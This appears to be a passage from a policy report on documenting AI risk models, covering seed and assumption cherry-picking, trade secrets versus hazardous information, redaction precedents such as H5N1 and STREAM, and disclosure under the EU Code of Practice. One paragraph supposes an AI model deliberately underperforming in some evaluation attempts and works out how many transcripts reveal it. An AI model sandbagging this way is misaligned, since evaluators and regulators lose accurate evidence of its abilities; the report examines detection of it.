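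A developer could run the model with twenty different seeds and report only the lowest result. Rerunning it with the recorded seed would reproduce that figure exactly, so the check would not reveal the other runs. With 10,000 samples, choosing the lowest result would typically lower the $8 million estimate by only about $0.5 million, but with few samples or a result close to the limit, it could change the decision.

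Running the model with new seeds can reveal whether the developer picked a seed that gave a low result. If the analyst tries 99 new seeds and every result is higher than the reported one, the developer either chose its seed or had a 1 in 100 stroke of luck. A standard could also remove the choice by having the outside reviewer supply the seed.

Choosing among assumptions is more serious, and rerunning the model with new seeds won't reveal it. A developer might run the example with independent steps, run it again with linked steps, and file only the $8 million result. Software can automatically log the time, inputs, code version and result of every run. The reviewer could then see the $40 million result too, and ask why the developer rejected it.

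## Deciding what may be withheld

A complete record contains code, customer data, expert answers and every rejected run. Competitors could copy some of this material, and attackers could use some of it. Developers often cite both risks together, but the two justify withholding material from different people. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold material from competitors, not from a regulator. Hazardous information, meaning content that would materially help someone cause serious harm or defeat a safeguard, becomes dangerous if it leaks from any reader, including a regulator.

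### What counts as a trade secret

The EU Trade Secrets Directive sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the wording follows the TRIPS Agreement, the world trade treaty on the subject.

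The US federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), is similar. It covers formulas, methods, compilations and computer code if the owner has taken reasonable measures to protect them and they have economic value because others don't know them. Since 2016, "others" has meant people who could profit from the information, rather than the public. A high risk estimate that would only embarrass the developer is therefore a doubtful trade secret, because a rival could do little with it. Both laws also let a rival work out the same information independently or by taking a product apart.

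The conditions give different answers for different parts of a risk model's record.

Developers have the strongest case for withholding the methods and data used to train an AI model, since rivals would pay a great deal for them. But risk modelers seldom need these details. They may need to know that the developer removed certain virology papers from the training data, for example, but not how the developer combined the remaining data.

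Unreleased evaluation results have commercial value because rivals can learn from them what the next product can do. Most of that value disappears once the product is released and customers can run the same tests. Results for a version without safeguards may stay secret for longer because outsiders can't test that version.

Customer numbers and detailed usage logs usually qualify for withholding. A rival learns much less from a single figure drawn from them, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

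A developer may have promised anonymity to the experts on its panel, which is a good reason to withhold their names but has little to do with competition. Publishing the experts' estimates would save a rival little money, since a panel like SaferAI's is cheap by a frontier developer's standards.

The formulas and simulation methods in a risk model's code are mostly public, but a particular combination of public parts can still be a trade secret under either law. Commercial value is the harder condition to meet. A consultancy that sells risk models could meet it easily, but an AI developer would have to explain what a competitor would gain by copying a spreadsheet that estimates another company's risks.

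A recent lawsuit suggests that courts may expect that kind of explanation. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI argued this would "eviscerate" trade secret protection. Its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI have published their summaries, according to the legal research group LawAI. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

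The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge denied emergency relief and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse the decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the court had published no ruling by 28 November. The dispute is also about publishing information, which threatens a secret far more than submitting it confidentially to a regulator does.

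### Why a regulator should still see trade secrets

A regulator doesn't sell AI models, so giving it a secret doesn't by itself help a competitor. The directive allows rules that require companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*, the EU's summary, describes disclosure as lawful when EU or national law requires it. If the recipient has a duty of confidentiality, as the AI Office does under EU law, the company can still argue that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret.

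Developers reply that someone could steal or leak the regulator's copy, that an official could leave for a rival and take the information along, and that a journalist or competitor could request the file under freedom of information law.

Developers already worry about staff leaving for rivals. xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought with them. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the case because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* states that even facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets. But a company may struggle to show what a rival did with such information, as xAI found.

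The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The warning concerns voluntary sharing. A regulator with legal powers depends less on goodwill, but it still depends on what developers write down, and a developer that expects leaks may record less.

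Leaks, officials leaving for rivals, and public records requests are good reasons to control how a regulator reads a developer's confidential material, but they don't show that the regulator can do its job without it. If the developer withholds a key assumption, the regulator can't judge the estimate that depends on it. The regulator can inspect the most valuable files on the developer's own computers, log who opens them, and bar officials from joining a rival for a period after they leave. The developer can mark its secrets when it submits them, as reactor companies do, so that the regulator knows what to protect when someone requests the records.

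### Information that helps an attacker

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separates information that strengthens an enemy from information that strengthens a competitor, which is the same distinction as that between hazardous information and trade secrets.

Bostrom also distinguishes several ways information can do harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. So can a general idea without details, since knowing that something is possible encourages people to try it. A document can also add to the risk by drawing attention to information that is already public, because this helps an attacker pick the most promising of many options.

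A detailed risk model compares an attacker's options, which draws attention to the most promising ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises companies to map the steps of an attack, state their key assumptions and work out which steps are the greatest obstacles. A list of these obstacles helps developers decide where to put safeguards, but an attacker would want it too.

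Three types of content deserve particular care:

| Type | What the record might contain | How it helps an attacker | What the public could read instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack pathway | The full sequence of steps, with the skills and tools for each | It saves planning | The kind of attacker, the kind of harm and the number of steps |
| Hardest step | The step most likely to fail, and how much AI improves the odds | It shows where to seek help | The success rate of the whole attack, or a range |
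| Weakness in a safeguard | A method that gets past a filter, or a route the filter doesn't cover | The attacker can use it immediately | How often safeguards failed in tests, with details after a repair |

The danger of publishing details depends on the subject. SaferAI could publish the steps of a ransomware attack because criminals and security companies already know them. A biological pathway may be much less familiar, and a step that is hard today may stay hard for decades. A weakness in a filter can be urgent but short-lived, since the developer may fix it within days.

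The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) turns similar distinctions into three levels of disclosure. The public would receive the research question, general method, main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and selected researchers, would also receive full threat descriptions and detailed methods. Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets would go only to parties such as the developer, the evaluator or a relevant government agency. The Forum suggests sharing weaknesses more widely after they are fixed or after a set period, for example 12 months.

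The Forum's reasons for keeping training data private include misuse and "proprietary concerns". A reader can't tell whether the concern is an attacker or a rival, or whether the regulator should have the data. The Forum also recommends keeping full descriptions of the most severe threats mostly private, even within trusted networks. If a standard applied this to risk models, the fewest people would check the estimates of the largest potential harms. Access to these estimates may need to be limited to very few readers, but at least one of them should be independent of the developer.

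According to the Forum, some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, because a developer that relies on such a claim to justify a release should let others test that claim. The developer may still have to withhold the test questions, which can be hazardous even if the model answers them badly.

Every additional reader adds some risk. If ten organisations each hold a copy and each has a 1 percent chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one loses its copy is nearly 10 percent. If a rival steals a trade secret, a court can award damages or order the rival to stop using it, but it can't make attackers forget a method they have learned.

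A reader should receive hazardous information only if they need it for a specific task and can protect it. Someone who checks the simulation code needs the probability of each step but not a description of how to carry it out. A biologist who judges one of those probabilities needs the description of that step but not of the others. A regulator can demand more information than either, but should meet the same two conditions.

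Redaction can draw attention to what it hides. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires because people infer that a secret must be valuable. If a developer publishes success rates for nine scenarios and blacks out the tenth, an attacker knows which one to study. Publishing ranges for all ten would avoid this. A developer that publishes every reassuring result and hides every worrying one has the same problem, because readers can infer that a missing result is worrying.

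### What secrecy costs

Outsiders find errors that a risk model's developers miss, such as the omission of 72 organisations from SaferAI's count of attackers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to evaluation methods.

Secrecy can also hide bad reasoning. Developers benefit from this, and they decide which passages to mark as hazardous. Suppose a developer based its most important probability on a short conversation with one consultant. If it marks that passage as hazardous, the public sees only a redaction and may assume the estimate was made much more carefully.

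Companies in other industries have abused this kind of control over evidence. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. They add that openness can correct excessive caution, because outsiders may find that a risk is smaller than the developer thinks.

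Publishing can be safer than withholding, even when a study describes an attack. In 2005 researchers modelled how many people a terrorist could kill by poisoning the US milk supply. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts that the US health department asked a journal not to publish the study. The journal published it anyway, arguing that the public should know about the danger and that open inquiry makes people safer in the end. Publication helps if someone can use the warning to protect the milk, but it helps less if defenders have no remedy or if a few officials could apply one without a public description of the attack.

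### The dispute over H5N1 research

The best-known attempt to publish research with the dangerous parts removed began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans, and had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Epstein (2025) notes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the natural virus had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but did not spread between humans.

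The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board had no legal power over the journals. In December 2011 all 23 members recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a "written, transparent plan" for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

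The government couldn't produce a secure way to share the details in time. The board's later report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (NSABB, 2012), records that officials were still looking for one four months after the recommendation. Meanwhile, 22 scientists and health officials at a World Health Organization meeting called for full publication. A presentation by Patterson (2012) lists as one conclusion from this period that publishing complete papers late was preferable to publishing redacted ones urgently.

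In March 2012 the board reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The majority thought that the papers would not allow misuse in the near term, that the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding the papers could damage international cooperation. New information had influenced them, including a clarification from Fouchier's team that the altered virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air.

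The six dissenters considered the same paper "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted that health officials could use knowledge of the mutations soon, because existing surveillance couldn't spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Later that year the board acknowledged that such decisions rest on informed but subjective judgements.

Board member Ken Berns explained the reversal more bluntly. He told Holtcamp that "they couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. In its official findings, the board emphasised the new information instead. Both reasons probably mattered, since the board asked about an access system at the March meeting and learned that none was ready.

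Before redacting anything from an AI risk model's documentation, a developer should set up a way for the contracted reviewer to see the removed material. If the reviewer has no secure computer and no signed agreement on the day the developer decides what to redact, nobody outside the company checks the estimate.

The authors' clarifications also show how much a judgement of hazard can depend on missing facts, which the developer may not have either. Holtcamp describes researchers who created an unusually deadly mousepox virus without access to classified information on smallpox that might have shown them the wider danger. AI developers should ask a security specialist to help classify such material rather than leave the decision to the modelling team alone.

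The board's November report listed four features that may justify restricting H5N1 research: the work makes a virus substantially more harmful, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and misuse would take little extra information or skill. The last three apply easily to AI risk models. Before withholding a passage, a developer could ask whether an attacker could use it soon, whether defenders have countermeasures, and how much the attacker would still need to work out. The board left open whether a study must have all four features, so a developer can use the list to organize the argument for withholding but not to settle it.

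It also described three kinds of restriction: changing the content, delaying publication and limiting distribution. Delay is useful when defenders are already working on a remedy, and the board suggested waiting until countermeasures were widely available.

### STREAM's rules for what to report

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and scored, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the comparison with humans, and how the results were interpreted. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

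The standard lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing points, on two conditions. They must state in the report that they gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party must provide a statement about them.

STREAM also shows how to redact a single test question. Its example removes the name of the virus, the gene and the laboratory steps. It keeps the question's structure and the approximate length of each missing passage, and states that the question is harder than 54 percent of the others. A reader can judge how demanding the test is without learning anything about the virus.

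A risk model could follow the same pattern. A developer that removes the description of an attack step can still publish what kind of evidence it used, how many experts gave an estimate, how much they disagreed, and whether the step is a key assumption. Readers could then see that an estimate came from a short conversation with one consultant, without learning what the consultant said.

STREAM has limits as a template. It measures how well a developer reports its evaluations, so a report on poor tests can still get full marks. It covers evaluation scores but not their conversion into probabilities. It also lets developers withhold other details when they "reasonably believe" that publication would be against the public interest, provided that a third party vouches for them.

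McCaslin and colleagues say little about what the third party has to confirm. For a risk model, the reviewer should state that she read the removed passage, that it is hazardous, that its public summary is fair, and that the estimate follows from the passage. The public would learn almost nothing from a statement that she "received" the material.

### When arithmetic reveals the missing number

Suppose the developer in the $8 million example decides to hide the probability that an attack succeeds. Its public report gives the total and the other factors: 20 groups, 5 attacks each and $2 million of harm per success. Anyone can recover the missing number:

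$8 million ÷ (20 × 5 × $2 million) = 0.04

Hiding a second factor helps only if readers can't find it elsewhere. If the developer also removes the harm per success, readers can still work out that the average harm is $80,000 per attempt. A reader who learns from an insurer that a typical success costs $2 million can then divide to get the probability of success, 0.04. This also works on a simulation's results if the parameters are independent, because dividing the average total by the other averages gives the average probability.

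The developer can publish a range instead of the exact probability. If the probability is between 0.02 and 0.08, the total is between $4 million and $16 million, so the public can see that it stays below the $20 million limit throughout the range. The developer must also withhold the exact total, because readers could use it to calculate the probability.

Publishing a range instead of the exact value can still reveal the value. If the range is 0.02 to 0.08, a reader who guesses that the developer halved and doubled the true value can multiply the two ends and take the square root to get 0.04. A standard can prevent this by fixing the ranges in advance, for example 0.005 to 0.02, 0.02 to 0.08 and 0.08 to 0.32. The report then shows which range contains the value but not where in the range it lies.

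When a total is close to the limit, a fixed range can leave the public unable to tell whether the developer met it. For example, a probability of 0.09 would give a total of $18 million, but the published range would give $16 million to $64 million. In such cases, a reviewer who has seen the exact value should state publicly whether the developer met the limit and how much that result depends on disputed assumptions.

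Other parts of the report can also reveal the withheld success rate. The calculation record lists 100 attempts, of which 20 pass the first step and 4 pass both, so anyone who sees those counts can work out that each step succeeds at a rate of 0.2. A test of the independence assumption can reveal the same rate. If the report says that harm would be $40 million with fully linked steps, a reader can divide by $200 million to get 0.2. The developer can instead say that the total would exceed the limit if the steps were strongly linked.

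Only some sensitivity results can be published without revealing a withheld value. "The estimate would reach the limit if the probability were 0.1" reveals only that the developer's value is lower, because anyone can calculate the 0.1 from the limit and the published factors. "The estimate would reach the limit if the probability were 2.5 times higher" reveals the value itself, even though it sounds vaguer, because readers can divide 0.1 by 2.5 to get 0.04.

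Before release, someone who doesn't know the hidden values should try to recover them from the public version, earlier reports and outside sources. Earlier reports matter because readers can compare ranges across reports to narrow down a value. If one report gives 0.02 to 0.08 and another gives 0.035 to 0.14 for the same parameter, the value must lie between 0.035 and 0.08.

The developer should also ask whether it needs to withhold this number. An attacker learns fairly little from an overall success rate of 0.04. If that rate were the product of two steps' success rates, 0.8 and 0.05, the separate figures would show the attacker which step to work on. Publishing the product and withholding the two separate rates would then protect the sensitive part and let the public check the total.

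### A procedure for each removal

A developer should make and record six decisions each time it withholds information. The entries below assume that it has a good reason to withhold the value 0.04.

| Decision | Rule | Entry for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Name trade secrecy or hazardous information; if both apply, justify each separately | Hazardous information: the figure would help criminals choose between attacks |
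| Reader | Decide for each class of reader, never for "outsiders" in general | Removed for the public; the regulator and the contracted reviewer receive it |
| Smallest removal | Remove only what causes the harm, plus anything that would reveal it | The probability, the exact total and the counts of successful attempts |
| Substitute | Give the reader something that still allows a check of the conclusion | A probability of 0.02 to 0.08 and a total of $4 million to $16 million |
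| Stated reason | Explain the removal where it occurs, as specifically as safety allows | "We give a range because the exact success rate could help attackers select a method" |
| Expiry date | Set a date or event after which the developer must publish or justify the removal again | When defenders have fixed the weakness, or after 12 months, whichever comes first |

A developer may withhold a passage only if it contains trade secrets or hazardous information. For trade secrets, the developer has to name the competitive harm that disclosure would cause, and the regulator still receives the complete passage. For hazardous information, the developer has to show how the passage would help an attacker, and each proposed reader has to show that they need it and can protect it. Embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and an unfinished analysis are not grounds for withholding.

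The developer can initially decide what to withhold, but the contracted reviewer should check a sample of the removals and every removal that affects a key assumption. If she thinks a removed passage is harmless, the public report should record her disagreement without revealing the passage. Otherwise the developer alone would decide whether its own reasoning is too dangerous to publish.

An expiry date keeps removals from becoming permanent by default. Permission to withhold an evaluation result as a trade secret could expire when the AI model goes on sale. Permission to withhold a weakness in a safeguard could expire after the repair, unless the same method of exploiting it works on other AI models. Some biological details may never be safe to publish, and the developer can renew those removals. But it should have to write the reason again each time, because the people who wrote the original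 may have left and the facts may have changed.

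## Who sees what under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets different disclosure rules for the regulator, outside evaluators and the public. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report on each of their most capable AI models, let evaluators test those models, and publish a summary with sensitive details removed. The Code handles trade secrets well, because developers can't cite them to withhold part of the Model Report from the AI Office. However, it never expressly requires developers to provide the formulas or code behind a risk estimate.

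### Legal standing

Article 53 of the AI Act, which is binding law, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with both articles. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. But Samwald and colleagues, who led the drafting, note that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

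The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that covers risk models. Meta has not signed, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global affairs chief, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to meet Article 55 if its AI models pose systemic risks, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

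Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate AI models, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office prefers to hold technical discussions with developers first and use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

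The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text shows no changes to Article 92, which covers evaluations by the AI Office.

### What each reader receives

| Reader | Material | Timing | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Framework, the company's general policy on serious risks (Measure 1.4) | Within five business days of its approval | Nothing |
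| AI Office | The Model Report (Measure 7.7) | By the time the AI model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later | Passages that national security law requires the developer to remove |
| AI Office | Further documentation (Measure 10.1) | On request | Anything the developer never wrote down |
| Outside evaluators | The AI model, with the information and resources to test it (Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5) | Before and after release | The risk model |
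| Public | Summaries of the Framework and the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | No fixed date | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

In the Framework, the developer must describe the levels of risk at which it will add safeguards and forecast when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level reached so far. The developer may give these forecasts as probability distributions and must justify them, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". The Code has no equally explicit requirement to state the assumptions behind an estimate of harm.

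The Model Report covers a particular AI model. It must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the safety margin, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last item is close to the entry on what would make an assumption false. Measure 7.3 then lists the supporting material:

- how the developer identified the risks
- uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the AI model and build it into other systems
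- a description of the results of the risk modelling
- the estimated probability and severity of each harm, with a justification
- a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers draw out the AI model's full abilities
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with the tasks, the scoring and any comparison with humans
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any other transcripts that materially informed the assessment
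- the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had
- the safeguards, including the limitations of the safety measures
- an outline of how the developer plans to develop the AI model over the next six months

The comparison with and without safeguards is especially useful. The AI Office needs to know whether an estimate is low because the AI model is incapable or because the developer trusts its filters.

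Five transcripts can show what a test looks like but will often miss uncommon behaviour. Suppose an AI model deliberately underperforms in 5 percent of its attempts. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one such attempt is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. The AI Office would need 59 transcripts for a 95 percent chance. The developer has to supply a "sufficiently large number" of samples if the AI Office asks, so the office should probably ask routinely.

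### Delays, updates and national security

A developer may send the AI Office its Model Report on the day it releases the model, so the Code doesn't give the Office time to check an estimate before the public can use the model. US reactor operators, by contrast, send the documentation with their application, and the regulator reads it before deciding.

The developer can also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. In the meantime, the developer must provide an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to contain anything from the Measure 7.3 list, so for up to three weeks the AI Office may have the argument that the AI model is safe without the estimates, scores and transcripts that support it.

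The Code's rules on updates suit AI better than the four-year cycle for reactors. Developers must revise the Model Report when they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example after a serious incident. If a change to the AI model triggers a revision, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They must also update the reports for their most capable AI models every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update must include a version number and a log of what changed and why.

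National security law is the only ground for redacting the Model Report. This exception could matter most for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, where a developer may work with classified material from its own government. A US company might be legally unable to send such material to the AI Office. The Code doesn't require the developer to mark what it removed, describe it in general terms or name someone who has read the removed material. All three would help the AI Office, and the first two would usually be possible without revealing anything classified.

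### Documents kept on file

For at least 10 years after releasing an AI model, developers must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, its integration into other systems, its evaluations and its safeguards. The AI Office can request any of these descriptions.

The Code also asks developers to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and their reasons for choosing particular methods. The file on a risk model fits better with these records than with the four detailed descriptions. The Code protects these records less than the descriptions, since it sets no retention period for them and lets developers gather them from different places when the AI Office asks.

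The Code doesn't require a frozen copy of the risk model either, so a developer that assembles its record two years after the decision could send a newer version by mistake.

### Outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires independent outsiders to evaluate the AI model in addition to the developer's own staff. "Independent" means not depending on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The outsiders must also have secure systems and expertise in the risk, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see.

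A developer can skip this evaluation if the AI model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators but couldn't appoint any, though it must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators should have enough time, computing power and access to evaluate the AI model properly. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Access can include the model's internal reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not store or analyse what evaluators type or what the model answers without the evaluators' permission.

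Measure 3.5 calls for the developer to give further evaluators free access after release and to select them by published criteria. The developer may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It has to justify any further delay, which is allowed only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

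Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report includes the evaluators' own reports where available, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If a developer's contract with an evaluator treats the findings as confidential, the AI Office might receive a Model Report without them. Developers should write an exception for the AI Office into every such contract.

The evaluators test the AI model, but the Code does not entitle them to see the risk model or check how the developer converts test scores into attackers' success rates. The Code mentions outside auditors only as an optional part of a company's risk management. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further than the Code requires because METR examined the reasoning as well as the AI model.

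### The public summary

Signatories publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Publishing the main assumptions will usually improve the assessment because outsiders find mistakes, as the gaps in SaferAI's published notes show. A developer could argue that publication is rarely necessary because the AI Office already has the full report, but that argument seems weaker.

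When a summary of the Model Report is necessary, it must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and the safeguards. The developer can remove details to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The first ground clearly covers details of how to bypass a filter. It applies less clearly to a description of how to make a pathogen more dangerous, which would help an attacker whether or not the filter works. The developer would still have good reason to omit that description, since publishing it would increase the risk the summary is supposed to reduce.

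The Code doesn't require developers to give a reason for each removal, provide a substitute such as a range, or set a date for reconsidering the removal. It also doesn't assign anyone to check that the summary is fair. The AI Office would be the obvious choice, because it has both the public summary and the full report. If the summary described a risk as low but the full report showed that one disputed assumption could raise it above the limit, a short comparison would reveal the problem.

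There is also no template for the summary, and companies don't have to label it, so it is hard to tell which public documents are meant to serve as one. Developers' general risk reports can contain everything Measure 10.2 calls for. Anthropic's August report, for example, includes verbal ratings and a long account of safeguards, but readers can't recalculate anything from it.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using an official form. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, from August 2026, many had so far given only cursory information or none at all. The Commission contacted developers that had not published the form. The Code's public summaries are more vaguely defined and have no form, so they will probably be even more uneven unless the AI Office sets out what it expects.

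### Can the AI Office re-run a risk model?

If the developer in the $160 million example signed the Code, its Model Report could describe the cyber attack scenario, list the evaluation scores and rate the risk only as "moderate", which Measure 3.4 allows. The AI Office could not tell whether the team had included the 40 extra criminal groups, or whether it had used any numbers.

The Code also accepts a table of probability and damage ranges. For example, the developer might report a 20 to 40 percent annual chance of $300 million to $1 billion in damage. The expected annual harm would then be between $60 million and $400 million, so the AI Office still couldn't tell whether the harm was under the $300 million limit.

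The estimate may not affect the decision to release an AI model. Signatories normally use levels defined by the model's abilities to help decide whether a risk is acceptable, and these definitions can optionally include risk estimates. A developer could therefore estimate the harm, report it as required, and release the model because its evaluation scores stayed below a threshold.

Appendix 3 is much more demanding about evaluations, the only part of the assessment that the Code requires to be reproducible. Testers must be as skilled as the attackers in the scenario at drawing out the AI model's abilities. They need enough computing power to repeat runs and enough engineering support to find bugs that lower the scores. They must also test whether safeguards hold up under attack and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The results could supply good parameters, but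 the Code sets no comparable requirements for the calculation that uses them.

The text arguably requires more than it states. Measure 7.3 calls for the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them", and its list of examples is only a minimum. The Code also provides that it should be interpreted in light of its purpose. A total is hard to understand without the formula, so the AI Office could reasonably insist on the formula and the key assumptions.

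A developer's lawyers could argue for a narrower reading because the Code specifies the number of transcripts for each evaluation but requires only "a description of the results" for risk modelling. They could also argue that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk. The broader reading probably justifies a request for formulas and assumptions when the risk is serious. It is harder to argue that the Code requires every developer to submit working code without being asked.

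| Part of the risk model | In the Model Report | What the AI Office could request |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas and code | A description of the results | The files, if the developer has them |
| Individual expert answers | Not mentioned | The answers, if the developer kept them |
| Evaluation scores | Full results, methods and sample transcripts | More transcripts, the test code, and access to the AI model to repeat the test |
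| Parameters from public sources | Only as far as they help explain the results | A list of sources and how the developer used them |
| Parameters from customer data | A description of current and expected use | The relevant data |
| Key assumptions | Assumptions about use, and conditions that would undermine the justification | The remaining assumptions and the alternatives considered |

### Articles 91 and 92

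The requests in the last column would rely mainly on Article 91 of the AI Act. It lets the Commission ask for the documentation that developers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. A risk model's code should qualify, since the AI Office can hardly judge whether a developer has assessed a risk properly without seeing how it did so.

But the AI Office can request only what exists. If the risk team chose "moderate" after an hour's discussion, the Office can ask for an explanation, but there is no calculation to re-run. It could find the assessment inadequate and demand a better one, but by then the AI model may have been on the market for months.

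According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may access the AI model itself to conduct its own evaluation. It may do so when the information from Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It must first consult the AI Board.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural rules. It allows the Commission to request source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. It can also appoint independent experts to do the work, after considering any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

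With this access, the AI Office could check an evaluation score thoroughly by rerunning the 32-step attack, removing the safeguards and trying better prompts. However, the "source code" in Article 92 is that of the AI model. A spreadsheet that multiplies the number of attackers by their success rates is not part of the model, so the AI Office would still have to request it under Article 91.

The AI Office also needs people to do the checking. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a similar figure for everyone there who works on AI safety. Re-running calculations looks feasible with that many people if developers hand over working files. If five developers each released three AI models a year, with a dozen risk models for each,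 and every re-run took the full 40 hours of the acceptance test, the total would be 7,200 hours, or the annual work of four or five people. Judging expert estimates and repeating evaluations would take far more time.

### Keeping the regulator's copy confidential

Developers object to full disclosure mainly because it could expose their trade secrets. When Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing AI models in Europe.

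Article 78 of the AI Act addresses this worry, and Samwald and colleagues confirm that it covers what signatories send under the safety chapter. The Commission and everyone else who applies the AI Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. This deletion requirement gives developers another reason to keep a full archive, because after several years theirs may be the only copy.

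Experts who evaluate an AI model for the Commission must meet the same confidentiality and security duties. The European Commission notes that members of the scientific panel have each signed a declaration of confidentiality.

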